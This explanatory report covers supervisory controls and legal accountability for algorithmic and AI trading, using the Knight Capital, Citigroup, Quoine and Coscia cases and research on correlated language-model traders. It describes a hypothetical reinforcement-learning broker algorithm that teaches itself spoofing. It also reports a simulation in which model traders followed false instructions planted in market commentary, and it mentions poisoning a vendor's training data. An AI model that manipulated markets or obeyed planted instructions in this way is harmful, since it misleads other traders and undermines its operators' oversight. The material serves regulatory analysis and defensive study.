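Article 16 requires real-time monitoring of algorithmic trading by both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk function that doesn't report to that trader. ESMA doesn't consider the head of the trading desk independent enough for the risk role, and it doubts that an IT department has the powers and tools to challenge a trader.

The monitoring system must produce an alert within five seconds of the relevant event, but the firm has to decide which events are relevant. An alert for unusually large positions might eventually draw attention to Acme. Article 17 also requires the firm to track its exposure continuously and compare its own records with those of brokers and venues. That comparison would find a missing trade, but it would not flag the Acme trades, because the firm's records of them are correct.

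RTS 6 doesn't require any control that checks the score itself. A firm could add one, such as an alert when two vendors disagree or when a score jumps while the price stays still. The second alert would often be wrong, because firms pay for fast news scores so that they can act before the price moves. Checking whether a feed has stopped updating is easier. ESMA lists stale-data warnings as an example of a sensible control, even for firms that don't use algorithms.

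Article 12 requires the firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately. To do this selectively, it must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client each order came from. Article 14 requires the firm to be able to shut down the algorithm itself without creating disorderly trading. ESMA expects the firm to be able to suspend an outside provider's algorithm without the provider's consent.

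A kill switch does not reverse completed trades. If staff stop the Acme program after an hour, the firm still owns $3 million of shares and has to decide whether to sell them. In the four-program fund, if staff had stopped the two programs that read the news score, the fund would still have held those programs' 800,000 shares, and the other two programs would have kept trading.

### Checks the next day and once a year

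Article 13 requires automated surveillance for market manipulation. The system must produce its alerts by the start of the next trading day, or by its end if the process is partly manual. It could detect the spoofing pattern described earlier, but it would not be expected to flag a firm that openly bought shares because of a wrong score. The FCA found that a few staff at some firms had to handle a large number of these alerts.

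Article 9 requires the firm's risk managers to assess and validate its algorithms, governance and emergency arrangements every year, and senior managers to approve the report. ESMA recommends that supervisors check how the report deals with AI. ESMA also concludes that the algorithms should be explainable, because compliance staff must have a general understanding of them. This goes further than FMSB, which wants firms to concentrate on outputs. The law firm CMS points out in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* that many AI tools may not be explainable. ESMA's guidance isn't binding, so its effect will depend on how national supervisors use it.

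An annual review gives staff time to ask where a program's inputs come from and what happens when one is wrong, though it is too slow to stop a bad trade. Its value depends on how thorough the firm is. Some of the ten firms in the FCA's sample left parts of RTS 6, including IT outsourcing, out of their self-assessments. The FCA asked two of the ten for attestations, which are formal confirmations used to make sure firms make progress, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

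### Approving, watching and reviewing

A person can oversee a trading system by approving each trade beforehand (often called having a "human in the loop"), by watching the system and stopping it when necessary, or by reviewing its trades afterwards. RTS 6 requires firms to watch their systems and review what the systems did. It requires a person to approve the release of an algorithm, but not each order it sends.

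The number of people needed to approve every order equals the number of orders per second multiplied by the seconds each decision takes. At ten seconds a decision, a system that sends 1,000 orders a second needs 10,000 people working at once. With 20 people, it could send only two orders a second. Approval would also delay each order by at least ten seconds, which is far too long for the currency dealer's quotes.

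The Acme program sends only one order every 30 seconds, so one person spending ten seconds on each could approve them all in a third of her time. But in ten seconds she could do little more than check that the order was for 500 shares at a normal price and matched a favourable score. To find the mistake, she would have to open the article and see which company it was about. If that took two minutes per order, this one program would need four people.

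ESMA considers trading algorithmic, and therefore subject to RTS 6, if a computer determined any detail of the order, such as its timing or quantity, even if a trader then authorised it. RTS 6 doesn't apply if the program only identifies an opportunity and a person places the order without an algorithm. Trading on the same news score can therefore fall under RTS 6 at one firm but not at another.

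A person who watches a system only has to deal with exceptions, so she can cover many programs at once. The drawback is the delay before she acts. Suppose an alert takes five seconds to appear and she takes two minutes to understand it and stop the program. In that time, the Acme program would send about four more orders, worth $100,000, and a system sending 1,000 orders a second would send 125,000.

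Someone who reviews trades the next day has time to read the article and trace the mistake to the vendor. By then the firm already owns the shares, but it can correct the company match and perhaps keep the mistake from happening again.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker-dealer that accounted for about 10% of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault in its order router caused the firm to buy and sell billions of dollars of shares that nobody had ordered. This account follows the SEC's order, which Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

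The router received "parent" orders and split them into smaller "child" orders. Knight had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began that day. The new code reused an on/off setting that had once activated a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. In 2005 Knight had also moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg when a parent order was complete, and had not retested Power Peg afterwards.

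Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When orders with the reused setting reached that server, Power Peg started and kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. The router turned 212 parent orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes.

Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, a program sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

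Senior staff noticed large positions building up at the open. Knight's main risk monitor, PMON, showed positions but not their limits, and it sent no automatic alerts, so staff had to know the limits to see that Knight had exceeded one. PMON also lagged when trading was heavy, which made its reports inaccurate. The unwanted shares collected in an account that held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where they had come from. Knight had no procedures to guide staff through such an incident.

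The account had a $2 million limit on its gross position, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. By the end of the 45 minutes, Knight was long about $3.5 billion in some stocks and short about $3.15 billion in others, for a net position of $350 million and a gross position of $6.65 billion. If the gross position had grown at a steady pace, it would have passed the limit within the first second. Knight ultimately lost more than $460 million.

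Prior approval of the 212 parent orders would not have helped, because there was nothing wrong with them and the fault came later in the chain. Approving the 4 million trades at ten seconds each would have taken more than 11,000 hours. An automatic comparison of the shares ordered with the shares traded could have stopped the router early, and the SEC criticised Knight for not having one. Knight had a price cap that limited orders to within 9.5% of the best market price, but it didn't apply to these orders because they had arrived before the open. ESMA now expects firms to check the running total of child orders against the parent order to prevent this kind of loop.

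### Citigroup, May 2022

At Citigroup Global Markets, more of the controls worked, but a person overrode many of the warnings. On 2 May 2022, a trader in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, but filled in the field for the number of units rather than the value and created a basket worth $444 billion.

At 8:56, the order system showed a pop-up with 711 warnings, according to the FCA (2024). Only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The list mixed soft warnings with hard blocks, which the trader couldn't override. The trader overrode all the soft warnings without noticing the mistake, but two hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the basket.

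According to the FCA, Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion in all, but the remaining $189 billion went to an execution algorithm designed to sell it in portions over the rest of the day. The firm sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake, which was 24 times the intended amount but less than 1% of what the algorithm had received. The algorithm's slow pace probably prevented a much larger sale.

The FCA fined Citigroup Global Markets about £27.8 million. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) imposed another £33.9 million for breaches of its rules, including the one on effective systems and risk controls for algorithmic trading. The regulators said some primary controls were absent or deficient, according to The TRADE's *Trader's error sees Citigroup Global Markets face £61 million penalty*.

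The 711 warnings may each have been justified, but together they made it hard to see that the whole basket was about 7,650 times too large. One hard block on the basket's total value would have been more useful, and ESMA now expects firms to limit the parent order as well as the child orders it is split into. A control on the child orders alone would have checked only portions of a sale spread over a day, many of them perhaps of ordinary size.

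Neither failure involved modern AI. Knight ran abandoned code, and Citigroup's trader used the wrong field. The lessons about controls still apply to AI models, because an unread warning or a limit that can't stop an order is just as ineffective when a neural network produces the order. The error in the Acme example is harder to detect. Knight could have compared its trades with its customers' orders, and Citigroup's trader knew the basket should be worth $58 million, but a firm that buys shares on a false news score has nothing similar to compare the trade with until the price moves or someone checks the article.

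### How far limits can bound an AI model

The Knight case supports FMSB's argument that independent gateway controls cap the damage a model can do. A working $2 million limit would have stopped the router even if nobody had understood Power Peg. But Knight and Citigroup both had limits, and large orders got past them because of how the firms had connected or configured those limits. FMSB also accepts that the protection would weaken if firms put AI inside the control layer, which it doesn't currently observe in wholesale markets.

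FMSB relies on human supervision as well as limits, but it mostly uses "supervision" to mean that a person watches the system and can stop it, without having to approve each action. This is largely compatible with the Bank of England's view that having a human in the loop for every action an agent takes is unlikely to be realistic. Industry participants told the Bank something similar about regulated firms more generally, according to the headline of Jakubowski (2026), *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*.

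The Bank's view changes little for the currency dealer's quotes, because nobody could approve them individually anyway. It matters more for slower work where a person still approves each step, such as rebalancing a pension fund once a week. If an AI agent takes over that work and the approvals disappear, the firm loses a control it was using.

An agent may also act without sending an order, for example by switching to a different data feed, changing another program's settings or asking for a higher limit. The gateway would not check these actions, only the trades that followed.

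A firm can reserve human approval for the actions with the largest consequences. RTS 6 already requires approval before a firm sends an order that its controls have blocked. The risk function must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it, for that trade only and in exceptional circumstances. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day, and ten of them change a limit, a data source or a large position. If each review takes five minutes, a person could review those ten in under an hour, while reviewing all 2,000 would take about 167 hours. However, the firm has to choose in advance which categories of action need approval, and an order for $25,000 of Acme shares would probably not be in any of them.

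## Who answers for a trade that no person chose

It can be hard to say who is accountable for a program's orders when nobody approves them individually. In this invented example, a vendor's software again confuses Acme with another company and gives it a news score of +0.5 instead of zero. In response, an investment fund's model generates an order to buy 100,000 Acme shares at about $50 each, which the fund passes to a broker.

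The broker's execution algorithm uses reinforcement learning to find cheaper ways to buy, and it has learned something like the spoofing described earlier. It displays an order to sell 20,000 shares, buys a few hundred from traders who have lowered their prices, cancels the sell order and starts again. As a result, the fund pays 2 cents less per share, which costs the sellers $2,000 in total. When the vendor's mistake becomes known, the price falls by 2% and the fund loses about $100,000.

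"Accountable" can mean four things here. The first is having caused the harm. The vendor's error led to the purchase and the fund's loss, and the broker's algorithm produced the misleading sell orders and the sellers' loss. The second is being legally liable, or having to pay compensation or accept a penalty under a particular rule. The third is having intended the result, and nobody at the three companies intended to mislead anyone. The fourth is being able to explain the trade to a client, a court or a regulator.

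Being liable for a trade is different from being able to explain it. The broker may be liable for sell orders it cannot explain, while a researcher who can explain them may not be liable. AFM states that firms remain fully accountable for what their trading systems do, however complex the technology. It also warns that firms may struggle to explain why an opaque model placed an order at a particular moment. These statements are compatible because the first is about liability and the second is about the ability to explain.

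### Which rules require intent

A firm can break RTS 6 or the American Market Access Rule by having inadequate controls. Nobody at Knight Capital wanted the router to make 4 million trades, but the SEC still penalised the firm.

The EU's main statute on market manipulation is the Market Abuse Regulation of 2014, and the UK kept a version of it after leaving the EU. Article 12 defines manipulation, and paragraph 1(a) covers orders that give "false or misleading signals" about supply, demand or price. "Signals" here means impressions given to the market, not the outputs of a program.

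| Rule | Where it applies | State of mind required |
|---|---|---|
| RTS 6 | EU and UK | None |
| Market Access Rule | US | None, though the controls only have to be reasonable |
| Misleading orders, Article 12(1)(a) | EU and UK | None in the definition |
| Spreading false information, Article 12(1)(c) | EU and UK | The person knew, or ought to have known, that it was false |
| Criminal manipulation, Directive 2014/57/EU | EU | Intent, though member states may go further |
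| Misleading impressions, Financial Services Act 2012 | UK | Intent to create the impression, plus a further element such as intent to make others trade |
| Spoofing, Commodity Exchange Act | US futures markets | Intent to cancel the order before it trades |
| Securities fraud, Rule 10b-5 | US | Intent to deceive, though many courts accept recklessness |

The broker's sell orders could therefore count as manipulation in the EU and the UK even though nobody meant to mislead the market. A criminal conviction would be much harder to get, because a company can intend something only through the people who act for it. Even for civil penalties, EU countries differ in how they apply the rules. In *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation*, a doctoral dissertation on EU law, Azzutti (2024) calls the system of liability and enforcement too fragmented.

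### Quoine v B2C2

Courts have had to look for a human state of mind behind automated trades, and the best-known judgment is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). B2C2 traded cryptocurrencies on an exchange run by Quoine. B2C2's software resembled a signal chain. Its first layer had 12 strategies that ran in sequence, each producing a price that the next used as input.

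The software first read the 20 best orders on the exchange. If there were too few orders, it would have had no price to work from and would have stopped, so Maxime Boonen, the B2C2 director who wrote almost all of the software, gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency.

In April 2017, the exchange Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own market-making program, which then lost access to prices from other exchanges. The program made an estimated 98% of the exchange's market-making trades, so orders dwindled. The exchange's software used the few that remained to value the positions of two customers who were trading with borrowed ether. By that valuation, they might be unable to repay, so the software automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

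B2C2's fallback price was the best available. On 19 April its software sold the customers about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the 13 trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because of unilateral mistake, a doctrine that can release someone from a contract if they made a fundamental mistake and the other side knew about it. But nobody on either side knew about these trades when they happened. The majority of the court therefore examined what the programmer, Boonen, knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept his fallback price, and whether he meant to exploit this.

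The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if an unexpected trade occurred. The majority accepted this and ruled that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2. They also held that the customers' mistake was about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the trades, so part of Quoine's defence would have failed anyway.

The majority relied on the software being deterministic, meaning that it always produced the same output from the same input. They reasoned that such a program can generally do only what its programmer has told it to do. This was true of Boonen's software, but not of every deterministic program. A neural network that has stopped learning can also be deterministic, even though nobody chose how it would respond to an almost empty exchange. If a network had produced the price of 10 bitcoin, its developer's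 state of mind would do little to explain why.

*Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on the Singaporean doctrine, focuses on programs that can respond differently to the same input. The court's method depends more on whether a person chose the response. The trial judge expected the law to develop, particularly for computers that could be said to have "a mind of [their] own".

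The majority also considered what the people running a program discover before a trade takes place, and this part of their reasoning works well for learning systems. If the broker's staff notice on Monday that the algorithm keeps cancelling large sell orders, and they let it run on Tuesday, they know what it is likely to do that day. A firm can't safely avoid such knowledge by refusing to look, because the court treats deliberately ignoring the obvious as actual knowledge.

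One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what a trader would have thought on seeing the trades and their circumstances. B2C2 saw them the next morning and emailed Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that people who trade through them do not accept every result of an obvious malfunction.

His test would work for a learning system, because it doesn't depend on anything the programmer planned. But it makes trades less certain. B2C2's software might have sold the bitcoin to someone else before anyone noticed the error, although Mance would have protected an innocent buyer. The majority answered that the parties had chosen automated trading without negotiating a right to review the results. The majority's approach suits fast markets better, provided that exchanges write clear rules in advance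 for cancelling extreme trades. Quoine had posted a notice about cancelling trades at an "aberrant value", but the court found that none of its contract terms allowed it to cancel these trades.

### United States v Coscia

Boonen's reasons for his design helped B2C2 win. In the American appeal *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Seventh Circuit, 2017), a trader's instructions to his programmer helped prove the trader guilty of spoofing.

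Coscia traded futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a later date. For about ten weeks in 2011, he used two programs that placed a small order on one side of the market and much larger orders on the other. In one round of copper trading, which took about two-thirds of a second, large buy orders helped him sell five contracts. He then placed orders to sell 184 contracts and bought five at a slightly lower price. He repeated the process tens of thousands of times and made $1.4 million. A jury convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud, the judge sentenced him to three years in prison, and the appeal court upheld the convictions and the sentence.

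Honest traders cancel many orders too, so the prosecution had to show that Coscia had planned to cancel his. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Polk, *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge*, the court distinguished orders that a trader cancels because of a later event from orders that he never wants filled.

Jeremiah Park, who designed the programs, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". The programs cancelled the large orders after a set number of milliseconds, when part of a large order had traded, or when the small orders had traded completely. Trading records supported Park's account. On one exchange, about 52% of Coscia's small orders traded, compared with 0.5% of his 24,814 large orders. When investigators asked Coscia why only the large orders had these cancellation rules, he said, "That's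 just how it was programmed."

The broker's algorithm in the Acme example could produce similar records even if no one gave it such instructions. Its developer gave it only the lawful aim of buying cheaply, and it learned to use sell orders by trial and error. The records would show what the algorithm did, but not that a person intended it.

Prosecutors could still look for someone who noticed the behaviour. If a test report described the cancelled orders and a manager approved the algorithm's release anyway, the report and the approval would be good evidence of intent. The AFM wants firms to document each version of a self-learning model, its retraining, changes to its objective and any human intervention. These records would help a court establish who knew what, but if nobody noticed the behaviour, they might show only that the firm was careless.

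### Tyndaris v VWM

An investor may also sue over what a seller said about a system. Li Kin-kan, a Hong Kong investor, put money into a strategy offered by Tyndaris Investments, a London firm. According to an article on the Michael Dukakis Institute's website, the strategy used K1, a computer system from the Austrian company 42.cx. K1 scanned news and social media to estimate investors' mood, made predictions about US stock futures and was meant to send trading instructions to a broker.

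The trades lost more than $20 million. *Can he be sued?*, a Bloomberg article by Beardsworth and Kumar, called the dispute the first known court case over investment losses triggered by autonomous machines. Financial Advisor's *Who to Take to Court When a Robot Loses Your Fortune* reports that Tyndaris sued for $3 million in unpaid fees, while Li's investment company, VWM, sued Tyndaris. Tyndaris denied exaggerating what K1 could do. The parties settled, so the court never ruled on who bears the losses of such a system.

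To decide whether a seller exaggerated what a trading system could do, a court doesn't need an explanation of individual trades. It can compare what the seller promised with what the seller knew about the system at the time. This would work for a system that learns, if the seller kept the version it had tested. If the model had changed repeatedly since the sale, later results would be weaker evidence of whether the original promises were true.

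According to Financial Advisor, the developer said K1 was not designed to decide on stop losses, which close a position once it has lost a set amount. He said it only produced two kinds of sentiment signal, one that Tyndaris could use to enter a position and one that it could use to change or leave it. If so, someone else decided how to turn K1's signals into trades, and a court would also have had to consider whether the loss came from wrong signals or from Tyndaris using them badly.

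### The Acme trade, company by company

The vendor in the Acme example caused the fund's loss but is probably the hardest party to penalise. RTS 6 and the Market Access Rule do not cover a company that only sells data. Article 12(1)(c) of the Market Abuse Regulation covers anyone who spreads misleading information, so it could apply if sending a score to subscribers counts as spreading information. But a regulator in the EU or the UK would have to show that the vendor knew or ought to have known the score was wrong. Complaints about confused company names that the vendor ignored would help to show this. In the United States, Rule 10b-5 would require intent or recklessness. The fund could sue for breach of contract, but data vendors commonly limit their liability to customers.

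The fund's purchase is unlikely to count as manipulation in any of the three jurisdictions. The fund wanted the shares, so its demand was genuine even though its reason was wrong. The fund's clients may still have a claim if it was careless about checking its data. In the United States, an investment adviser can breach some of its legal duties to clients through negligence alone, and the SEC's actions against AXA Rosenberg and Two Sigma show that faulty models can lead to penalties. In the EU and the UK, a fund manager that trades only through a broker may fall outside RTS 6, but it still owes its clients care and skill. The fund's position would be worse if it had received reports of the cancelled sell orders and kept using the algorithm.

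The broker faces the most legal risk. In the EU and the UK, its sell orders probably meet the definition in Article 12(1)(a), and its testing and surveillance may also have fallen short of RTS 6. In the United States, the spoofing offence that Coscia committed applies to futures, not to Acme shares. The SEC would have to use broader rules against manipulation, which require a guilty state of mind. If nobody at the broker knew about the sell orders, a case about inadequate controls would be much easier to prove than a manipulation case.

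A named manager at the broker could also face action. Article 12(4) extends the EU definition of manipulation to people who take part in a company's decision to carry out the conduct, as far as national law provides. This is hard to apply to a manager who approved an algorithm but never knew about the sell orders. American regulators can penalise someone for failing to supervise another person who broke the law, but they may struggle to identify that other person if the conduct came only from a program. The UK has a more direct rule.

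### Senior managers in the UK

The UK introduced the Senior Managers Regime for banks in 2016 and extended it to most other financial firms in 2019. Each senior manager needs a regulator's approval and has a written statement of the business areas they are responsible for. The PRA expects banks to make a senior manager responsible for algorithmic trading.

If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can act against the manager responsible for that area. It must prove that she failed to take the steps that could reasonably be expected of someone in her position. It doesn't have to show that she intended the breach or knew how the algorithm worked.

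Suppose the manager at the broker had insisted on tests for misleading orders and made sure staff reviewed the surveillance alerts. If the algorithm then traded in a new pattern that neither the tests nor the alerts covered, she would have a good defence, though the broker might still be liable. If the surveillance team had sent her 40 alerts about the sell orders and she had ignored them, her position would be much weaker.

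The regulators can apply similar reasoning to technology from an outside supplier. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of the British bank TSB, £81,620 over the bank's failed move to a new computer system. The PRA found that he hadn't taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed its main IT supplier properly. The case suggests that a manager can't simply rely on a vendor's assurances, though it didn't involve AI or trading.

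Under the regime, someone has a duty to ask questions, but she may not be able to get useful answers. A manager could run careful tests and still be unable to explain the trade to a client. The regime also covers only people at regulated firms, so managers at the vendor would probably fall outside it.

### When someone plants the error

The analysis changes if the vendor's score was wrong because someone had tampered with its data. Azzutti distinguishes four ways AI trading can be involved in manipulation. The system can be the victim, it can have unintended effects, people can deliberately misuse it, or it can engage in misconduct by itself. Tampering makes the vendor's system a victim, while the broker's learned sell orders are closer to misconduct by the broker's system itself.

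Article 12 clearly covers some forms of tampering. An attacker who posts a false report of a takeover of Acme is spreading misleading information through the internet, as paragraph 1(c) describes. He knows the report is false, so he can't escape liability just because only a program acted on it.

It is less clear whether Article 12 covers an attacker who secretly mislabels a vendor's training data, since he hasn't published anything about Acme. The AFM suggests reinterpreting "any other behaviour" in that article to cover poisoned data that creates misleading impressions and materially affects prices.

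Both the general words in paragraph 1(a) and the more specific words in paragraph 1(b) give that reading good support. Paragraph 1(b) covers behaviour that affects or is likely to affect a price and that uses any "form of deception or contrivance". Secretly changing data to move a share price seems to fit this description.

The attacker would have two reasonable arguments against it. First, paragraph 1(d) specifically prohibits false inputs to a benchmark (a published figure, such as an official interest rate, that contracts refer to), so he could say that the legislators would have mentioned false inputs to trading models if they had wanted to prohibit them. Second, he could deny that his changes were likely to affect a price, since their effect depended on what the vendor's customers later did with the scores. The first argument is fairly weak, because general words such as "any other behaviour"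 exist to cover methods that nobody listed. The second would be a more serious problem for the regulator, particularly if only a few small funds used the scores.

A court might also hesitate to impose a criminal penalty based on a new interpretation, because people should be able to know in advance what is a crime. Legislators could settle the matter by amending Article 12 to cover inputs to trading models. Even if the article doesn't apply, the attacker may have committed a computer crime by breaking into the vendor's systems.

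### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody may be responsible for some of the things learning machines do. His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if he has enough knowledge of its behaviour and enough control over it.
2. A learning machine changes its behaviour through experience, so its maker and operator cannot always predict or control it.
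3. Neither the maker nor the operator is therefore responsible for some of its actions.
4. The machine can't be responsible either, because it isn't the kind of thing that can deserve blame.
5. For some actions, nobody is responsible.

Matthias thought society would have to either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility no longer covered every case. He was writing about learning machines in general, but the broker's sell orders fit his argument well because the developer didn't foresee them and the staff who ran the algorithm didn't choose them.

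A common reply is that people who deploy a system accept its risks. The broker couldn't predict a particular sell order, but it knew that a program rewarded only for buying cheaply might find unacceptable ways to do so. It chose to use the program, kept the profits and could have switched it off. This reply challenges the first premise by basing responsibility on the decision to take a risk rather than on control over each result. The Singapore Court of Appeal also asked whether the programmer could have had a type of mistake in mind, and did not expect him to foresee the exact trade.

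The reply works well for deciding who should pay. Trading losses are mostly financial, and a broker can set aside money for them, limit what the program does or decide not to use it. The law also holds employers liable for some wrongs they did not know their employees were committing.

The reply is less convincing as a basis for blame. A firm might test its algorithm thoroughly, monitor it closely and still face a kind of behaviour that no expert had anticipated. It would be fair to make the firm compensate the sellers, but not to send one of its managers to prison for fraud. The reply also doesn't settle how to divide the loss when several companies have each accepted part of the risk. The vendor, the fund and the broker could each argue that the loss came from a risk one of the others had accepted.

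In trading law, the gap is widest for offences that require intent. To address it, Azzutti proposes a definition of manipulation based more on harm, combined with several layers of criminal and administrative liability. He also recommends stricter rules for riskier AI systems, as in the EU's AI Act. A definition based on harm would make it easier to penalise the broker for its learned sell orders. But an honest purchase of 100,000 shares can also move the price and cost other traders money, so the definition would have to separate misleading conduct from the normal effects of trading.

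### A sponsor for every agent

Liability is of little use if nobody can find the company responsible. This could become a problem if AI agents traded with one another or created other agents to do part of their work. AFM proposes that every agent able to submit, change, route or cancel orders should have a "sponsor-of-record", either a person or a legal entity such as a company. If such an agent created another, the new agent would inherit its creator's regulatory status.

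If the broker's algorithm created a second agent to choose trading venues, for instance, the broker couldn't avoid responsibility by saying that no employee had built or approved it.

AFM describes this as a measure for a possible future. Agents can't yet reach most markets on their own because they must trade through brokers and pass the access checks of trading venues. Those intermediaries already connect an order to a customer. AFM is more concerned that agents might trade through unauthorised routes that bypass these checks. It suggests that a system where many agents trade with each other might then need a licence as a trading venue. A requirement to register a sponsor would be hard to enforce on such routes, since the people using them would have reasons to ignore it.

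A sponsor would also need enough money to pay for the damage. If a developer could register a shell company with $1,000 in the bank as the sponsor, the injured traders would know whom to sue but would recover almost nothing. Regulators could require sponsors to hold capital or insurance, though this would make agents more expensive for small firms to use.

As worded in AFM, the proposal covers agents that can handle orders. An agent that only reads the news and produces scores would not need a sponsor, even if its score for Acme led the fund to buy $5 million of shares.

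## How machines reading the same signals can move a market together

The false score for Acme led one fund to buy 100,000 shares, but a vendor normally sells the same score to many customers. If 40 funds respond the same way, together they buy 4 million shares, worth about $200 million. Each order can be within its own fund's limits, and nobody at any fund knows that the other 39 are buying.

Separate traders may buy or sell the same things at the same time because their inputs or methods are alike, which is called correlated trading. Programs can also move a market together by reacting to one another, because one program's trades change the prices and volumes that others use as input. Programs that learn from their own results may settle into a pattern that benefits all of them, even though they exchange no messages and nobody has told them to cooperate. A single episode can involve more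 than one of these mechanisms.

### How shared errors add up

A market can absorb many independent mistakes because they largely cancel out, as when one trader buys too much and another too little. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the traders are language models that tend to err in the same direction.

They split each trader's action into two parts. The corrective part responds to the gap between a share's price and its true value, for instance by buying a share that is worth $120 and trades at $100. The remainder is everything else, such as a response to a recent price trend or to the tone of some commentary. If σ² is the variance of one trader's remainder, ρ is the average correlation between the remainders of two traders, and N is the number of traders, the variance of the average remainder is:

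Var = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks towards zero as more traders join. The second term, ρσ², doesn't depend on N, so the variance can't fall below it. Ross and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48.

| Number of traders | Variance with this correlation | Variance if the traders were independent |
|---|---|---|
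| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.0111 | 0.0021 |
| 1,000 | 0.0100 | 0.000021 |

Increasing the number of model traders from 10 to 1,000 removes only about a tenth of the variance, compared with 99% if the traders were independent. Even an unlimited number of these models would average out their errors no better than about two independent traders. These figures measure variation in the models' trading decisions, so they don't convert directly into price changes.

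The estimates come from seven language models that responded to the same 64 invented scenarios, which varied the gap between price and value, the recent trend, the volatility and the views of analysts. The researchers averaged five answers per scenario, fitted a straight line to each model's response to the gap, and kept the part the line didn't explain. They then compared all 21 pairs of models.

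More capable pairs had more similar remainders. The researchers measured capability with a test of knowledge and reasoning and a public ranking based on users' preferences, neither of which involves trading. Capability and whether a pair came from the same company together accounted for roughly half of the variation in correlation among the pairs.

The link is plausible but less certain than the reported significance suggests. Every model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model can affect many of the results. A high correlation also doesn't have to mean a shared mistake, since good traders would take trends and analysts' views into account and might well do so in similar ways. Ross and colleagues accept that the remainder can include sound reasoning, so the floor partly measures competent agreement.

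### A simulated market with language-model traders

Ross and colleagues next put language models into a simulated market for a single asset. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds, and dropped to 90 after two-thirds. In each run, copies of one model traded alongside "noise traders", simple programs that bought and sold at random. The models saw the price, their own cash and holdings, and an imprecise estimate of the true value.

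When this information was accurate, the market worked better as language models replaced noise traders. Tracking error, the average distance between the price and the true value, fell steadily. With only language models in the market, it was about 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three on the general tests, but it traded the most cautiously and so corrected the price more slowly. Agreement among the traders helped here because they all bought when the asset was underpriced.

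In another experiment, every agent received eight pieces of market commentary in every round. In the control version, the commentary was generic and pointed in different directions, and the models still tracked the true value better than noise traders did. In the other version, all eight pieces claimed the displayed estimate was 25% to 30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower figure. When only language models traded, the tracking error was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone.

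Just after the jump from 100 to 120, for example, the price is still near 100, so an agent that trusts the estimate of 120 buys. An agent that first lowers the estimate by 25% gets 90, concludes that the asset is too expensive and sells. Since every agent has read the same commentary, adding more agents increases the selling. Every order moved the price towards the true value when the commentary was generic, but with the false commentary, only 68% of the Gemini model's orders did, along with 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's.

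The design probably makes the effect larger than it would be in a real market. The commentary was unanimous, was never corrected, and included instructions for the agents. The experiment therefore partly measures how readily a model follows instructions it finds in its data. Commentary of this kind is closer to planted content than to ordinary bad news. The false tariff report of April 2025, by comparison, contained a claim, and traders decided for themselves how to respond.

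All the language-model traders in a run were also copies of the same model, so they were bound to act alike. The market experiment therefore doesn't test whether capable models from different companies would destabilise a market by agreeing. That conclusion depends on combining the simulation with the panel of seven models. The experiment ran each condition only five times with accurate information and three times with the commentary. A fivefold increase is probably too large to be due to chance, even with only three runs, but the ranking of the three models is less certain.

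### August 2007

One example of similar portfolios predates language models. In the week of 6 August 2007, some of the most successful quantitative hedge funds in the United States suddenly lost large amounts of money, although the overall share market was fairly calm. Khandani and Lo (2008), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, quote press reports that one Highbridge fund had lost 18% by 8 August and that a Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week. Lo is also one of Ross's co-authors.

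The funds were mostly "market neutral". They bought shares that their models rated highly and shorted an equal value of shares rated poorly, so that a general rise or fall in prices would have little effect. Many of them probably ranked shares by similar measures, such as a company's book value relative to its share price. Academics had published these measures years earlier, and anyone could calculate them from company accounts, so the funds could end up with similar holdings without buying a signal from the same vendor.

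Khandani and Lo propose that one or more large funds had to sell quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on unrelated investments such as mortgages. The sales moved prices against every fund with similar holdings. Those funds then reduced their own positions, which moved prices further.

Borrowing made the process faster. Suppose a fund has $100 million of capital, owns $300 million of shares and is short another $300 million, so that its positions total six times its capital. The shares it owns fall by 2% and the shares it has shorted rise by 2%. The fund loses $12 million, which leaves it with $88 million of capital and $600 million of positions. To get back to six times its capital, it must cut its positions by $72 million. A 2% price move therefore forces it to close 12% of its portfolio. It does so by selling the shares it owns and buying back those it shorted, which pushes prices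 further against other funds with the same positions.

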